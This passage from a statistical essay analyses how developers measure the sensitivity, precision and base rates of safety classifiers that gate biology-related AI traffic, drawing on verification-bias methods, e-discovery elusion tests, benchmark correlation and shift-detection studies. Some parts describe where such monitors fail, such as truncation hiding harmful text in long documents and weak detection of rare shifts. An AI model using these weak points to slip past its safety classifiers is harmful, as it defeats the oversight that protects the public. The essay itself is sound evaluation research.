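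### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. It assumes that the exchanges nobody read contain the same share of harm as the ones somebody did read, separately for flagged and unflagged exchanges. For a gate, the formula is

corrected sensitivity = (F × f) / (F × f + U × u)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and f and u are the shares of each that reviewers found harmful among those they read.

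Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of a cancer scan. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Counting only patients with a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. Correcting for the missing biopsies scales the 50 cancers up to about 67 and the 5 up to 50, which lowers sensitivity to 67/117, or 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

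The correction works tolerably with five misses. With two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one, 87%. With none, u is zero and the formula gives 100% whatever the sample size. Our reviewers found no misses in 1,000, so the corrected figure is still 100%. A single miss would have lowered it to 0.8%.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study with 5,000 people, of whom about 10% had the disease and about 10% got a definitive test. They measured accuracy as the chance that a sick person scores higher than a healthy one, and set its true value at 0.75. Corrected accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 across five random choices of whom to verify. Over 2,000 repetitions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time. They calculate that the study was about as precise as one that verified everyone in a group of 100. Harm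 is about 10,000 times rarer in the gate example than disease was in their simulation, so a gate audit of similar size would do far worse.

Published medical results have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer. The study found no false negatives, but a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

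The correction also assumes that the decision to check an exchange depends only on the gate's result. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because the information that would reveal a problem is missing. A random sample satisfies the assumption by design, but a sample built from user reports or suspicious accounts doesn't, and will usually contain too many misses. Reviewers who skip garbled or encoded text because they can't read it will find too few misses. Conversations picked by investigators, like some of those in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, may be excellent for finding weaknesses but can't be used to estimate what share of harmful traffic gets through.

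A prostate cancer study shows how heavily the correction can depend on one unusual case. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended the formula to three screening tests and applied it to 403 men. Of the men who were negative on all three tests, 220 had no biopsy and only one did, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The formula uses him to represent the other 220. The correction hardly changed the sensitivity estimates, so he presumably didn't have cancer, but if he had, the formula would have counted all 220 as having cancer. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

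### Using prior knowledge

Some readers will object that nobody believes the gate missed 3,000 weapons requests in a million exchanges. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general form of this objection. It warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decisions, and says "it is better to be candid than conservative." It argues for combining the data with a prior, a statement of what values seemed plausible beforehand.

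That seems right, but it doesn't make the audit any more informative. Suppose a developer expects five misses per million unflagged exchanges, with higher numbers less and less likely (an exponential prior). After 1,000 clean checks, the expected number falls from 5.00 to 4.98. The 95% upper bound is about 15 misses per million, so the sensitivity is probably above 35%. That is far better than 0.27%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the starting belief. If that belief came from counting earlier flags, it depends on the same gate whose misses are in question.

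*Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2 × 2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) uses priors to fill in a table when researchers have checked only the positive results. One of its motivating cases is a study of mouth lesions in which 243 patients had an abnormal brush test and a follow-up biopsy. The biopsies confirmed disease or precancer in 93 of these patients, a precision of 38%. Patients with normal brush tests did not have biopsies, so the test's sensitivity is unknown.

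To test the method, they took a complete breast MRI study of 182 women and hid the negative row:

| | True number | Estimate from the positive row | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 74 | 77 | 71 to 99 |
| Women without cancer | 108 | 106 | 40 to 295 |

The estimates are close to the true values largely because the priors were. The prior put the average false-positive rate among women without cancer at 29%, and the true rate was 26%. Dividing the 28 observed false positives by 29% gives an estimate of 98 women without cancer, before any further modelling. A prior centred on 5% would have led to a very different estimate.

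Antonijevic and colleagues prefer a version that also uses the known total of 182. It gets within one woman of both true numbers, but its other estimates make this result less impressive. Its estimate of the false-positive rate has a mean of 8.9% and a median below 0.1%, and 28 false positives among about 109 women should have made such a low median impossible. The prior had a mean of 9.1%, so the false positives seem not to have influenced the estimate at all. The median estimate of the number of missed cancers is zero, but there were three.

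They acknowledge that the results depend on the priors and can't identify a unique table. A gate has a more extreme version of this problem. If eight of the flagged exchanges are harmful, there could be ten harmful exchanges in all, which would mean a sensitivity of 80%, or a thousand, which would mean a sensitivity of 0.8%. Distinguishing between these cases requires checking unflagged traffic.

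### Discarded documents in legal review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of emails for the ones they must hand to the other side. They use keywords or a classifier to discard most of the collection, and the other side wants to know what was discarded. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20% on average. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

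The usual check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The law firm Sidley describes a US case in which a court-appointed special master worked with the parties on an order that required an elusion test. Samples for these tests typically contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

That is enough for many lawsuits because relevant documents are common. Suppose a search finds 100,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. If a sample of 2,400 discarded documents contains no relevant ones, at most about 1,100 relevant documents remain among the discards, and recall is at least 98.9%. For our gate, 2,400 clean checks would still allow about 1,250 misses, compared with only eight successes. Even in legal review, Webber warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a small sample with no relevant documents can give a "misleading impression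 of perfect recall". He describes splitting both the retrieved and unretrieved documents into groups and sampling the two sets at different rates, much like the score-based plan above.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, adds that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and advises sampling the documents that reviewers kept too. If a developer assumed that all of the gate's 508 flags were correct and knew of the two misses, it would report a recall of 508/510, or 99.6%. The true figure is 8/10, or 80%, because only eight of the flags were correct.

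ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* lists what a reviewer needs to set the sample size: the number of relevant documents found, the number discarded, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected share of relevant documents among the discards. Our example gate found 8 relevant exchanges and left 999,492 unflagged. If the lowest acceptable recall is 80%, the gate can miss at most two relevant exchanges, or about two per million unflagged. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is this low would take a sample of 1.5 million exchanges with no misses, which is more than the example contains.

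A developer with more traffic could measure the miss rate directly. Reviewers would need to find roughly 100 misses to estimate it to within about 20%. At two misses per million, they would have to read 50 million unflagged exchanges. If every miss were in the technical group, they would need to read only about 475,000 unflagged exchanges from that group.

### Who reads the unflagged exchanges

People won't read 475,000 exchanges, but a language model could read them and pass the suspicious ones to an expert. This is probably the only practical way to run a large audit. However, experts would then judge the flagged exchanges while a model judges most of the unflagged ones. De Groot and colleagues warn that treating two such standards as one leads to what they call differential verification bias.

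De Groot and colleagues give the example of a test for broken elbows. Patients who couldn't straighten their arm had an X-ray. Most of those who could got a phone call a week or so later, though 181 of them had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those 181 X-rays to estimate what X-rays would have shown for everyone, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the study's 97% target. A phone call misses some fractures that an X-ray would find. Similarly, a language model used in place of an expert may miss some harmful exchanges, especially if it was trained on similar data to the gate. A developer can estimate how many it misses by having experts also read a random sample of the exchanges that the model labelled harmless.

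Reviewers may also see less of a flagged answer than of an unflagged one, because the gate can cut it off partway. A shadow deployment avoids this by letting every answer finish, so Cunningham and colleagues' month of shadow traffic would suit a random audit well. The developer would need to publish how many unflagged exchanges reviewers read, how they picked them and how many were harmful.

### Seventy-five trials of fifteen prompts

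All these bounds treat each check as a separate piece of evidence, but some checks repeat one another. In RefusalBench, the matched-prompt benchmark, Weidener and colleagues sent their 15 openly harmful prompts to each model five times. Seven models, including all four Claude models, refused all 75 times. The published 95% interval for these models, 95.1% to 100%, counts the 75 responses as separate evidence, although they came from only 15 prompts.

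The lower bound comes from a formula by the statistician Wilson, which for a perfect score reduces to n/(n + 3.84). With n = 75, it gives 95.1%. But if a system treats a prompt the same way every time, the four repeats of each prompt add no information, so n should be 15 and the lower bound is 79.6%.

When repeated trials of a prompt are partly correlated, statisticians divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent trials. Here m is the number of trials per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if repeats are independent and 1 if they always agree.

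| What counts as independent | Effective number | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial (ρ = 0) | 75 | 95.1% |
| Trials correlated at ρ = 0.5 | 25 | 86.7% |
| Every prompt (ρ = 1) | 15 | 79.6% |
| Every template | 8 | 67.6% |

The last row is there because Weidener and colleagues generated the 15 prompts from eight templates, one for each type of protein-design task. If a gate reacts mainly to a template's fixed wording, the 15 prompts may amount to only eight separate tests.

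A perfect score gives no information about ρ, but the main benchmark does. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only 6 of 703 matched trials, and they would have disagreed much more if results for the same prompt often varied between attempts. ρ is therefore probably close to 1 for Claude, which makes 79.6% the better bound on how often the gate would refuse new prompts of this kind. The 95.1% bound applies only to how often it would refuse these same 15 prompts if someone sent them again.

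The same correction widens the intervals for benign prompts. Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of them, with a published interval of 27.6% to 39.6% based on 235 trials. Using the 47 prompts as the sample size instead gives an interval of about 22% to 48%.

Weidener and colleagues do make a correction of this kind elsewhere. They estimate that the odds of refusal are 21 times higher for Claude models than for the others. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 when they group the trials by prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 when they group them by model. They call the wider interval the honest one because the comparison is between 4 Claude models and 14 others. Even that interval may be too narrow if the Claude models share a gate, since the four would then be closer to a single observation.

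### Users and sessions

In production traffic, one person can produce many similar exchanges. Suppose an auditor reads 50 complete sessions of 20 exchanges each and finds nothing harmful. The auditor has read 1,000 exchanges, but a successful jailbreak may make a whole session harmful, so the safe choice for n is 50. The upper bound is then 6% of sessions, whereas 1,000 exchanges drawn separately would have given an upper bound of 0.3% of exchanges. But complete sessions are easier to judge, because a request that seems innocent alone may look harmful only to someone who has read the previous ten.

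Drawing exchanges one at a time gives a valid bound for that month's traffic, even if one person sent all the harmful ones, but not for the next month's, when different people may attack. If the ten harmful exchanges in the example came from ten unconnected people, and the reviewers somehow knew about all ten, catching eight would give a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 49% to 94%. But one person might have sent the eight that the gate caught, and another the two that it missed. The gate would then have stopped one of two attackers, and the 80% sensitivity would mostly reflect how many times the first attacker tried.

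## How rare misuse affects what the rates mean

The gate in the running example flags only one benign exchange in 2,000, yet about 98% of its flags are wrong because harmful exchanges are rare. On a benchmark, where harmful items are common, most flags from the same gate would be right.

### From error rates to precision

Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and FPR for the false-positive rate. Out of all exchanges, a share π × Se is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR is benign and flagged. Precision is therefore

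precision = (π × Se) / (π × Se + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In the example, the two terms are 8 and 500 per million, which gives the 1.6% calculated earlier.

The same rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see what each number contributes:

odds that a flagged exchange is harmful = odds that any exchange is harmful × (Se / FPR)

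Statisticians call Se/FPR the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times likelier the gate is to flag a harmful exchange than a benign one.

| What the rates cover | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.001% | 80% | 0.05% | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| Technical traffic only | 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 16 | 1.6% |
| Half-harmful benchmark, benign half technical | 50% | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
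| Half-harmful benchmark, benign half from all traffic | 50% | 80% | 0.05% | 1,600 | 99.9% |

Counting only technical traffic makes harm 100 times more common and the likelihood ratio 100 times smaller, so precision stays the same.

Precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision on production traffic, as the benchmark rows show. SciHazard, for example, contains 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 benign ones, so a gate that flagged its questions at random would have a precision of about 80%.

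Even if the example gate caught all ten harmful exchanges, its precision would rise only to 2.0%. For half its flags to be correct at 80% sensitivity, its false alarms would have to fall from 500 to 8 per million benign exchanges.

Precision also depends on who counts as a misuser. If one of the hobbyist jailbreak testers described earlier added 900 attempts to the million exchanges, and the gate caught 80% of them, the gate would make 728 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, for a precision of 59%. But only 8 of the 1,228 flags would involve the people the developer was originally worried about.

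### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A developer who knows the flag rate f and both error rates can run the calculation backwards. The flag rate is π × Se + (1 − π) × FPR, and solving for π gives

π = (f − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate, then divides the result by Youden's J, which scales it up to allow for missed cases.

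The estimator works well when the content it counts is common. Suppose a topic classifier with a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 1% marks 3% of traffic as biology. The estimated share of biology is 2.1%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.9%, the estimate rises only to 2.2%.

With rare misuse, the estimator has to find a tiny difference between two nearly equal numbers. The example gate flags 508 exchanges per million:

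| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated harmful exchanges per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.049% | 80% | 22.5 |
| 0.050% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.051% | 80% | −2.5 |
| 0.050% | 40% | 20 |

Halving the assumed sensitivity doubles the estimated number of harmful exchanges. The estimate more than doubles if the assumed false-positive rate is just one fiftieth lower, and becomes negative if the rate is one fiftieth higher. Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, which hides evidence that the inputs are too imprecise.

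To estimate the base rate to within 5 per million, the developer would need to know the false-positive rate to within about 4 per million. Measuring it that precisely at 95% confidence takes roughly 120 million exchanges confirmed to be benign. A developer who had labelled that much traffic could estimate the base rate directly by counting the harmful exchanges in it.

Using a false-positive rate from a public data set doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's single-exchange classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat and 0.038% of production traffic. If someone took the WildChat figure as the classifier's false-positive rate and assumed 80% sensitivity, the estimator would give about −780 harmful exchanges per million.

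The flag rate can still give an upper limit on the number of harmful exchanges. The example gate flags 508 exchanges per million. If every flag were correct, 80% sensitivity would imply 635 harmful exchanges per million, and the true number can't be higher at that sensitivity. The limit depends on the assumed sensitivity, and at 8% it would be 6,350 per million.

### What is public about actual misuse

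Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains the closest thing to a public count of misuse. As far as Anthropic knows, it is the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic searched a 30-day period for users linked to "adversarial state institutions" and counted about 35 separate research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential. Scripps News, which carried a CNN story on the report, described the 35 as efforts with potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic uses that phrase one sentence earlier, about the wider range of activity it has found on its platform.

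Nobody outside the company can calculate a base rate from the 35 efforts, because the biology section doesn't give the total number of users or exchanges in those 30 days, or how many of the 35 had dual-use potential. The search also left out anyone without a link to the institutions in question, so it wouldn't have counted a lone amateur trying to make a toxin.

Counting research efforts is also a problem because one effort can involve a single exchange or thousands. One researcher in the report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks, while a reseller's customer had Claude draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Suppose 5 of the 35 efforts count as harmful and each involved 2,000 exchanges. The rate of harmful exchanges would be 10 per million if the platform handled a billion exchanges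 that month, and 1 per million if it handled ten billion. If each effort involved 20 exchanges, both rates would be 100 times lower.

It is also uncertain whether any of Anthropic's five case studies involved misuse in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic says the people in them are working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm. It banned them after finding they had evaded its regional restrictions or hidden the purpose of their work. Other experts can't check its judgement because it withholds the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents.

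Two of the case studies involved toxins, and the gate let most of that work through. Anthropic says this was intended, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The exchanges it let through were therefore true negatives under the policy in force. Fable 5's broader policy covers toxicology and molecular design, so the same requests would probably count as harmful under it, which would raise the base rate even if users' behavior stayed the same.

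Gates can also lower the base rate on the models they protect by pushing people to other models. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. In another case, the developer of a platform that served dozens of life scientists built a feature that sent biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. A count on a strictly gated model would miss both kinds of traffic. The platform also reached Claude through a service that didn't retain data, which hid the content of its users' exchanges.

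### How costly a miss has to be

Whether a precision of 1.6% is acceptable depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let C_fp be the cost of flagging a benign exchange, C_fn the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that a particular exchange is harmful. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_fn, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

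p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If missing a harmful exchange is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the gate should flag an exchange only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should flag any exchange with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and nearly all its flags may then be wrong.

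The example gate prevents 8 misses but raises 500 false alarms, so it is better than no gate if a miss is more than 62.5 times as bad as a false alarm. This average can hide a badly placed threshold. Suppose 400 of the false alarms, but only one of the 8 catches, come from exchanges that scored just above the threshold. Flagging those exchanges is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 400 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the developer should keep the gate but raise the threshold.

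The p in the formula also differs from a classifier's score. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, and 99% of the examples that score 0.99 are harmful. In production traffic with 10 harmful exchanges per million, an exchange with that score has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, by Bayes' rule. A developer who thought a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should set this classifier's threshold at about 0.99. So a threshold of 0.5, like the one in Anthropic's production gate, doesn't mean that flagged exchanges are more likely than not to be harmful.

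### Catastrophes and blocked medicines

The argument for accepting low precision is that the worst biological misuse would be so harmful that even a tiny chance of it outweighs a lot of inconvenience. Suppose a false alarm wastes $10 of someone's time and a catastrophe costs a trillion dollars. The example gate is then worth having if each missed harmful exchange has more than about a one in 1.6 billion chance of causing the catastrophe.

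Anthropic makes this argument without the numbers. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. Its assessments had found that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't get anywhere else. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. For users who never ask about biology, the broad gate was better than that delay.

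But blocking research can also do great harm. Anthropic acknowledges that work on a treatment often involves the dangerous thing itself. Manufacturers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A gate that covers toxicology and virology will therefore block some of the most valuable work in medicine.

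Anthropic's own research shows what outside scientists were missing. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes protein-design and analytical chemistry tasks typical of early drug development, which the company carried out with a combination of its Mythos and Opus models. At the time, it blocked life science research tasks in its most capable model for other users. In *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the trade publication pharmaphorum reports that AI researchers reacted angrily at Fable 5's launch when they learned that it rerouted biology and chemistry questions.

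Wrongful blocks can also carry a tiny chance of a huge loss. If one wrongful block in ten million delays a medicine worth $100 billion, the average wrongful block costs an extra $10,000. The example gate would then need each miss to have at least a one in 1.6 million chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe, which is much harder to defend than one in 1.6 billion.

Both kinds of error do less harm when the alternatives are good. A scientist whose request falls back to Opus 5 still gets an answer, and Anthropic says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific capability. An attacker may also get a useful answer from Opus 5, or take the request to another company, so C_fn should include only the harm that flagging the request would prevent. The case for accepting low precision is strongest when a model can do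 something dangerous that no other available model can, and much weaker for help that people can easily get elsewhere.

Nobody has good estimates of how much harm false alarms and missed harmful exchanges cause, so people can defend almost any threshold by choosing estimates that suit it. A developer could at least publish how many extra false alarms it accepted for each additional harmful exchange caught when it last moved the threshold. Readers could then decide whether they agreed with the tradeoff.

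### Different gates for verified users

A single threshold applies equally to a university virologist and an anonymous new account, although the same question is much less likely to be harmful coming from the virologist. Verified-access programmes let developers use that difference by checking who a user is and then applying a more permissive gate or offering a more capable model.

Take 100 million exchanges with the same proportions as before, so that a million are technical and 1,000 are harmful. Suppose verified scientists send half of the technical exchanges but only 10 of the harmful ones, and the gate has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups:

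| Group | Technical exchanges | Harmful | Caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified scientists | 500,000 | 10 | 8 | 25,000 | 3,125 |
| Everyone else | 500,000 | 990 | 792 | 24,951 | 32 |

Switching off the gate for verified scientists would remove half of all false alarms and reduce overall sensitivity only from 80% to 79.2%. Raising the threshold for everyone enough to remove as many false alarms would probably let through far more harmful exchanges.

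This result depends on how well the verification works. If attackers stole credentials or passed the checks, and 200 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges came from verified accounts, switching off the gate for verified accounts would reduce sensitivity from 80% to 64%. A verified user may also have the laboratory and skills to act on a dangerous answer, so each miss could do more harm. That would justify a stricter gate than the low base rate alone would justify.

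Academic credentials are not enough to decide who should have access. The people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists, and a check for a university post or publication record might have given many of them access. Anthropic concludes that access to the most dangerous capabilities will require signals about both the account and the institution, and enough retained data to detect misuse.

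According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. It considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic has several such arrangements. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a separate programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's later page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes.

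These programmes also change the published rates for everyone else. If the verified scientists in the table moved to a separate service, the flag rate on the remaining traffic would fall from 0.051% to 0.026% and precision would rise from 1.6% to 3.1%, with no change to the classifier. Anyone comparing a developer's figures from before and after such a programme needs to know which users the later figures exclude.

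### When the traffic changes

Traffic also changes without any decision by the developer. Suppose benign chemistry and biology questions double during exam season, from about 1% to 2% of the million exchanges, while the number of harmful exchanges stays at ten. The gate would then flag about 1,008 exchanges instead of 508. If the developer put this flag rate into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old false-positive rate of 0.05%, the estimate would be about 635 harmful exchanges per million, roughly 60 times the true number.

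Error rates can also change as people find new ways to phrase things, and the developer may not notice because production traffic is unlabeled. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect such changes from the classifier's scores alone. The study first appeared in June, and the figures here come from a corrected version.

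The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of scores below that cut-off in each set. It raises an alarm if the largest difference, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds the alarm level. Leong set this level using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or jailbreaks from public collections. Leong ran four open classifiers on five kinds of change, with two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, or 800 runs in total. A run counted as a success if the alarm went off after the change and did not go off in a matching stream without a change.

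The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It never missed a change completely, and all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. With the smaller window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. The delay depended on both the classifier and the change. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with one small classifier and 86 with Google's much larger ShieldGemma.

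These results are good, but the problem was easy because the changed prompts were mostly harmful and the original ones harmless, so the share of harmful prompts jumped from almost none to nearly all. Leong says the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not loss of accuracy. One of the five changes was also partly accidental. The software cut long texts to their first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 texts meant to hide a harmful passage in a long document, the classifiers received only the harmless part.

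In simulations with a smaller share of changed prompts, the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time only once that share reached 20%. An alternative that keeps a running total of small deviations reached the same detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Even 4% is 40,000 per million, or 4,000 times the base rate in the example. If harmful exchanges became 100 times more common, they would still make up only 0.1% of traffic.

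A developer could monitor only technical traffic, where the same hundredfold rise would bring the harmful share to about 9%. Larger windows would also help. If harmful and benign scores never overlapped and benign traffic stayed the same, about two million exchanges would be enough to detect a rise to 0.1% of all traffic. But benign traffic does change, and the exam season in the example changes ten times as many exchanges as this rise would.

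Leong found this problem on a small scale. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. Using representative traffic to set the alarm threshold should reduce these false alarms, but the developer would have to reset the threshold as the mixture changed.

The developer also can't learn the new error rates from an alarm. Leong tried to adapt the classifiers after an alarm without labelling any new prompts. For each prompt, a classifier gave a set of possible labels (harmful, benign, both or neither) that was supposed to contain the correct label 90% of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the set contained the correct label only 18% to 40% of the time. Reweighting the old calibration examples to resemble the new traffic raised this figure by 39 percentage points for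 one classifier, but by at most 1.5 points for the other three. The test was harsh because all the calibration examples were benign and all the new prompts were harmful. For most of these classifiers, though, the developer would have had to label new exchanges to find out how much the error rates had changed.

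## Who decides what counts as harmful

To calculate a gate's error rates, researchers must label each exchange for whether the system refused and whether it should have. Many studies show that the refusal label is reliable but do much less to check the harm label, even though deciding whether a protein-design request is dangerous is far harder than recognising a refusal.

Weidener and colleagues report two high agreement figures for RefusalBench, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.887 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.941. Both concern how the models responded, while the harm labels came from fixed rules, so neither figure shows whether biologists would agree with the labels.

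### What the agreement figures measure

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater used each label the same number of times but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 0 when the raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree on every item.

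Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching program with a panel of three language models on 150 prompts. The two agreed on whether the reply was a refusal in 146 cases (97.3%), and in the other four the program missed hedged refusals that the panel caught. The published kappa is consistent with the panel counting 54 refusals and the program 50. Those counts would give a chance agreement of 54.7% and a kappa of (0.973 − 0.547) / (1 − 0.547) = 0.94.

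Kappa can fall to near zero when one label is very rare, even if reviewers almost always agree. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 production exchanges and each marks two as harmful, but not the same two. They agree on 99.6% of the exchanges, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) reports a real case in which all 473 prompts in one group received the same consensus label and a version of kappa for several raters was −0.001. Raw agreement is therefore worth publishing alongside kappa.

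Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Both can give more weight to disagreements between distant categories. The RefusalBench panel sorted replies into five categories: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive.

The 0.887 is probably not a standard alpha. Researchers normally calculate alpha once for a whole data set, and it falls to zero when agreement is no better than chance. Weidener and colleagues averaged a separate value for each reply, and the lowest possible value was 0.333, when all three judges chose different labels. Their mean and standard deviation fit a simpler measure, the share of judges who chose the most common label. If they used this measure, the judges were unanimous on about 68% of replies, split two to one on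 30%, and all disagreed on 2%. Correcting for chance would then give an alpha of roughly 0.64, if every disagreement counts equally.

Weidener and colleagues say the judges in three-way splits disagreed about the type of refusal, because 256 of the 257 replies ended up labelled as refusals or non-responsive. But they broke ties by choosing the strictest label. Only two of the five labels are forms of compliance, so any three different labels include at least one that is stricter than compliance. The tie-break would have produced this result even if two of the three judges thought the model had complied.

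Other studies support the view that refusals are easy to recognise. Li and colleagues tested their refusal detector on 500 hand-labelled replies, and it got 498 right. In *BioTIER*, the paper behind SecureBio's benchmark, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had three small language models judge whether each reply contained the information requested. The three agreed about 96% of the time. Checking for the information is better than checking for a refusal because, as *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) points out, a reply with a warning or a redaction may still contain useful information. But this check doesn't settle whether the user should have had that information.

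### Four sources of the harm label

The obvious way to check whether a gate does what its developer wants is to compare its decisions with a written policy. Anthropic calls the rules behind its classifier a constitution, and it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the latest version. But someone has to apply the rules to each exchange, and one new clause can change many labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tests a clause under which an assistant that agrees to help with a harmful request breaks the policy, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one data set, the detection rate of two classifiers that had not been trained on this clause was about 12 percentage points lower for these violations than for the kinds they had been trained to detect.

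Experts can consider context that a rule leaves out. Each BioTIER prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it can also remove the disputed requests that would be hardest for a gate to classify. Experts who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much risk to accept. Wintermute and colleagues, whose 14 experts wrote and reviewed their tasks, say that a biosecurity refusal test has no single correct answer. They would hold a consumer chatbot to a different standard from a platform for verified scientists.

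Official lists give the most repeatable labels, since anyone can look up whether a toxin is on one. Li and colleagues took 1,548 substances from sources such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, US drug schedules and European chemical regulations. But governments wrote these lists to control materials, and information about a listed material may be harmless. Lists also miss dangerous requests that name no listed organism, such as a request for ways to get around the screening of DNA orders. Marshall and colleagues include such requests, and record whether a pathogen is on a control list only as a secondary tag.

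A language model can label far more exchanges than experts can, but its accuracy depends on the question. Li and colleagues had three models rate the severity of questions on a five-level scale, using a table that combines legal status with apparent purpose. The models' consensus matched the experts on about 329 of 360 questions and was one level off on the rest. The weighted kappa, which penalises near misses only lightly, was 0.96. A one-level error can still matter if it crosses the line between allowed and blocked.

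Models did much worse when they had to judge how harmful an answer was. With a simple prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed poorly with the experts' scores (weighted kappa 0.147), while Li and colleagues' method, which uses checklists and web searches, reached 0.774. The comparison favours their method because the expert scores use the same formula, including a severity level that the three models had already assigned. Simple graders still have obvious weaknesses. When Li and colleagues added safety warnings to harmful answers without changing the harmful content, the score from StrongReject, an older grading method, fell by more than half.

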